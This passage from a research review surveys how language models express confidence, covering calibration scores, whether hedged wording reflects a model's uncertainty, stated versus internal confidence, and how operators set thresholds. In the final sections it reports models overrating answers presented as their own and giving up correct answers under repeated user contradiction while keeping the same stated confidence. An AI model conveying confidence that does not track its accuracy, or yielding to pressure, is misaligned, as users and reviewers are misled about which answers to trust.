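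The gains did not extend to factual recall. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, ECE was 0.623 for the chat version, 0.702 after training on reasoning and 0.624 after reinforcement learning. Across two factual datasets, the chat version declined to answer 2,492 questions, while the reasoning versions declined only 76 and 63. When the version without reinforcement learning answered questions that the chat version had declined, it got 3.7% right, with an ECE of 0.717. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, however, also did better than its chat counterpart on factual questions (0.324 against 0.515). *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), from outside EMNLP, reports more favourable results, with reasoning models better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings, including on datasets that mainly test knowledge.

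*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, tested models that take images as well as text. On a set of university-level questions, OpenAI's o3, which can use images as part of its reasoning, had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.245 for o1, which reasons in text, and 0.321 for GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model. Accuracy explains little of this, since o3 got 74% right and o1 70%. The cause is hard to establish because only two of the models tested reason with images, and both are closed OpenAI products. The other one, o4-mini, did much worse than o3 on several tests.

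Xuan and colleagues also tested the prompt that had worked best in 2023, which asks for several guesses, on two open Qwen models using questions with images. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, it barely changed ECE, which went from 0.467 to 0.462 in the smaller model and from 0.431 to 0.447 in the larger.

More recent reasoning models can still be badly overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled mathematics answers from three small open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), a study from outside EMNLP. The models mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, whether their answers were right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5. One of the three, Qwen3-8B, had an ECE of 0.344 on mathematics and 0.469 on other questions. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct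 answers lowered its ECE on mathematics to 0.315 but raised it on other questions to 0.515.

An obvious remedy is to reward calibration too, by subtracting each answer's Brier score from the reward. This cut ECE to 0.145 on mathematics and 0.312 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues argue that the bunching limits how much such a reward can achieve, because reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. In their analysis, the push on the model's raw score η_i for stating a particular confidence value is

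$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here π_i is the probability that the model outputs that value, u_i is the expected reward for outputting it, and J is the average reward. If the model almost never outputs 0.3, π_i is close to zero for that value, and the model hardly learns to output 0.3 even where it would be the best value.

Their fix is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They let the model attempt each question 50 times and set the target confidence for each attempt halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's own result (1 or 0). For a question the model gets right 30% of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15, so the targets average 0.30 over all attempts. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model gets used to stating low confidences.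 It learns the reasoning only from correct attempts. After this fine-tuning, the calibration reward lowered ECE to 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on other questions, and accuracy rose slightly. AUROC on the other questions was still only 0.71.

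## 2024 to 2026: whether a model's wording reflects its own uncertainty, and what users can rely on

Few people ask a chat model for a percentage, so they judge how sure it is from its wording. "Carl Bessai produced the film" sounds surer than "I think it was Carl Bessai". In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (EMNLP 2024) tested whether that wording reflects the model's own uncertainty. Faithfulness is how closely the decisiveness of a claim's wording matches how consistently the model would make that claim if asked again. If a model gives one birth year half the time and another year the other half, stating either year without a hedge is unfaithful because it hides the inconsistency.

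### Measuring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues split a response R into n assertions. They score each assertion's decisiveness (dec) and the model's confidence in it (conf) between 0 and 1, and subtract the average gap from 1:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\right|$$

Suppose a reply states flatly that Barack Obama is a politician and adds that he was "possibly" born in 1961. If the first claim scores 1 for both decisiveness and confidence, and the second scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for confidence, the gaps are 0 and 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so faithfulness is 0.8. The model hedged the second claim more than its confidence warranted, but hedging too little lowers the score in the same way.

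Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim after seeing only the response. The researchers used Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, to estimate it. To measure confidence, they asked the model each question 20 more times and used Gemini Ultra to count the new answers that contradicted the original one. Five contradictions out of 20 give a confidence of 0.75. The answer "Hawaii" does not lower the model's confidence in "Honolulu, Hawaii" because the two answers don't contradict each other.

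A plain average of these faithfulness scores would favour models that are usually confident, because unhedged wording matches high confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore averaged the scores within ten bands of confidence and gave each band equal weight. Under this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, a set with many questions about obscure people and works. Adding examples of good hedging to the prompt lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4's best score was 0.63, and no model exceeded 0.59 on the other set, Natural Questions.

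Even the 0.70 is weak evidence of faithful hedging. A model that worded every answer as if it were 50% sure would miss by 0.25 on average across the ten bands and score 0.75, even though its wording would not distinguish one answer from another. A model can therefore score higher by hedging more, even if it doesn't hedge more on the answers it is less sure of. Yona and colleagues also plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak correlation. The result for ordinary prompts is firmer because the models did not hedge.

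### Faithful and wrong

If a model has learned a false birth year and states it without hedging every time, its decisiveness and confidence are both 1. Its faithfulness is therefore perfect, even though every answer is wrong. To be calibrated, the model would have to word the claim as doubtful, which would make it unfaithful.

Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness as a goal partly because a model in principle always has access to its own inconsistency, but often can't identify which of its claims are false. A model that can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which would help nobody. They also argue that a model misrepresents its own state if it expresses doubt about a claim it makes every time.

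Both points are reasonable, but users mostly want to know whether an answer is right. Faithful wording helps them only to the extent that inconsistent answers are more likely to be wrong. Inconsistency can be a weak sign of error. In the 2023 experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo's sampled probabilities, which measure much the same consistency, were badly calibrated on common misconceptions.

### MetaFaith

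*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, which covered mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning as well as factual recall. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without any instruction about uncertainty, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

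Liu and colleagues also compared a judge model's decisiveness scores with people's ratings of phrases such as "I think". The 2024 scoring method had a correlation of only 0.21 with those ratings, against 0.67 for Liu and colleagues' method, so the 2024 scores for hedged answers are rather rough.

They then tested whether methods that improve calibration also improve faithfulness, using four models and four datasets. With temperature scaling, the faithfulness score rose in eight of the 16 combinations and fell in five. Two other methods had far lower scores than the 0.51 to 0.62 measured without them. Fact-and-Reflection (FaR), which prompts a model to list relevant facts and reflect before it gives its confidence, scored between 0.17 and 0.29. Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), which gives irrelevant tokens less weight when it estimates uncertainty, never scored above 0.17.

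Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration methods can harm faithfulness, but the low scores with SAR partly reflect where the confidence estimates fell. If answers had fallen into all ten confidence bands, even the worst possible wording would have scored at least 0.2, so some bands must have been empty. SAR is also a way of estimating confidence, not of rewording answers. The broader claim that faithfulness and calibration are separate properties is better supported. Across datasets, the correlation between faithfulness and ECE was weaker than 0.25 for nine of the 16 models. For four others, all from the Tulu 3 family, it was between 0.30 and 0.58, so they tended to be more faithful on datasets where they were worse calibrated.

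Their remedy, also called MetaFaith, needs no retraining:

1. A fixed "master" prompt tells a strong model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write an instruction about expressing uncertainty.
2. The best version of that instruction describes the answering model as very good at sensing what it knows, and gives examples of hedging phrases.
3. The operator puts the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that comes before every conversation.

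Faithfulness rose by up to 61%, and accuracy stayed about the same. In absolute terms, a model's average score rose by at most 0.30 compared with no instruction and 0.24 compared with a simple request to hedge.

Much of this gain seems to come from the hedging phrases. On PopQA, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-knowledge from the instruction but kept the phrases. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 with the simple request, about 0.69 with the phrases and 0.75 with the full instruction. Across the four models tested, the phrases alone produced between half and just over three quarters of the improvement. Since hedging every answer the same way can also score 0.75, these averages do not show how much better the models became at choosing which answers to hedge.

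Human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons, and they agreed closely with each other. This is good evidence that people like the responses, but a preference test does not measure whether people make better decisions with them.

The remedy may not work for reasoning models. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in work outside EMNLP, found that prompts designed for ordinary chat models did not make reasoning models more faithful. Different ways of estimating a model's confidence also gave conflicting results on the same chains of reasoning.

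### Stated and internal confidence

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (EMNLP 2025), Ji, Yu and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's internal state governs how much uncertainty its wording expresses. This direction correlates only moderately with the model's actual uncertainty about the meaning of its answer.

Stated confidence scores have a similar problem. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, the August 2026 preprint on 30 models, compares a model's stated confidence with the probability it assigns to its chosen option. The correlation averaged only 0.135 for individual answers, but it was 0.483 when the researchers first averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt. Comparing averages therefore makes stated confidence look more informative than it is for any one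 answer.

Instruction-tuned models had an average verbalized ECE of 0.287, against 0.191 for base models, which have had only pretraining. The instruction-tuned models tended to state confidence near the top of the scale, often with token probabilities close to 1. Starting the prompt with criticism, approval or even irrelevant text raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the internal probability.

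### What an ordinary hedge tells the user

Most of these experiments asked the model to express uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside EMNLP, looked at the hedges that models produce without being asked. It put 142 factual questions to five open models, once in full and once with the main reference removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief".

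The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Their wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. These rates imply that a user who ignored every hedged answer would lose 11% of the right answers and reduce the error rate among the remaining answers only from about 44% to 40%.

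Half of the prompts deliberately omitted information, which made the test harder than ordinary use. When the reference was missing, the models asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong. The main result also holds for complete questions, where 77.7% of the wrong answers had no hedge. The setup may have discouraged hedging, because the system prompt asked for concise answers and the reasoning models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The share of errors without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

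So a hedge is a weak warning, and the absence of one is hardly any reassurance.

### Judging an answer as someone else's

An operator can ask the model to rate an answer after giving it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Findings of ACL 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense found that the rating depends on whose answer it appears to be. They showed six open chat models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer was in the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it was in the user's message.

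The models assigned higher confidence to the same answer when it appeared to be their own. The table shows the average differences on MMLU, the set of exam questions. In the first row, confidence is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answer | Extra ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.158 | 0.098 |
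| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.268 | 0.261 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with 0.076 to 0.222 more confidence in answers presented as its own. Flattery would produce the reverse, with higher confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

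Users can reduce a model's overconfidence, though not eliminate it, by copying its answer into a new user message and asking for a rating there. This takes one more request and works with closed models. Each MMLU question has one right option out of four, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The average totals were between 198% and 315% when answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

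The MMLU test may also overstate the benefit. The researchers asked about each of the four options, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Anything that lowers all confidence scores will reduce ECE on such a set. The improvement was mostly smaller on mathematics problems, questions about misconceptions and exam questions without options, where the average reduction in ECE ranged from 0.063 to 0.181.

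### Thresholds

An operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers needs confidence scores that vary, but the scores that models state often cluster at a few values. If a model rates 80% of its answers 9 out of 10 and the rest 10, the operator must either accept every answer or accept only the 20% rated 10.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), also from the Findings of ACL, offers a fix for cases where token probabilities are available. The fix is to average the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. A model that puts 60% on "9" and 40% on "7" would get a score of 8.2 instead of 9. This raised the area under the accuracy-coverage curve by 2.3 points, with no extra computation.

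Coarse scores can still help compare answers. In a small test in the August 2026 preprint, gpt-4.1-nano answered each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting the votes by the model's stated scores raised this to 78.3%.

Since stated scores are often miscalibrated, the operator should choose the threshold for accepting answers from a labelled sample of the actual task, and that sample needs to be fairly large. If 90 of 100 accepted answers are right, the true rate could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. With 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to 88% to 92%.

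Kim and Kang's results suggest that changing the prompt can undo this work, and a new version of the model can also undo it. In the August 2026 preprint, stated confidence followed internal probability more closely in Llama 3.1 than in Llama 3, but less closely in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. Each update therefore needs a new check, even if the new model is more accurate.

A single threshold may also fail for some patients. Testoni and Calixto (ACL 2026) tested nine models on 2,364 medical questions and on versions that mentioned the patient's identity. These mentions disrupted calibration, and describing a patient as homosexual consistently lowered performance. A hospital could miss this if it checked its threshold only on all patients together, so it should measure accuracy above the threshold separately for each group.

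### Passing answers to a person, and deciding what to trust

Some systems let the model decide when to pass a question to a person. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examined this with a method from research on human perception. Four non-reasoning models answered questions and reported their confidence, then chose whether to commit each answer to a user or abstain. Their reported confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model can therefore act consistently on its stated confidence and still pass on the wrong questions.

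A good confidence score must also change when the answer changes. If it barely differs between right and wrong answers, a reviewer cannot use it to decide which to check, however stable it is. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), an EMNLP 2026 workshop paper, tested whether confidence stays the same when only the wording of the prompt or the answer changes, and whether it differs between answers with different meanings. Most methods did well on the two wording tests but struggled with the test of meaning.

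When token probabilities are available, the August 2026 preprint recommends looking for answers with high stated but low internal confidence, then abstaining or sampling more answers. With a closed model, the operator can ask the question several times and send it to a person if the answers differ. Neither method catches an error that the model makes confidently every time, so reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted answers.

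Individual users sometimes test an answer by arguing with it. *Geometric Parrots* (October 2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, found that models could abandon a correct answer under repeated contradiction and report almost the same confidence in the new one. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Luna's adjusted rate of giving way was 61.3 points, yet its average stated confidence rose by 0.033. No model's average moved by more than 0.079 in any condition, although two of the models often gave no usable confidence value. Asking the question again in a new conversation, without hinting at the expected answer, is more informative. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, the model may be repeating the same mistake, which can only be checked against a source independent of the model.
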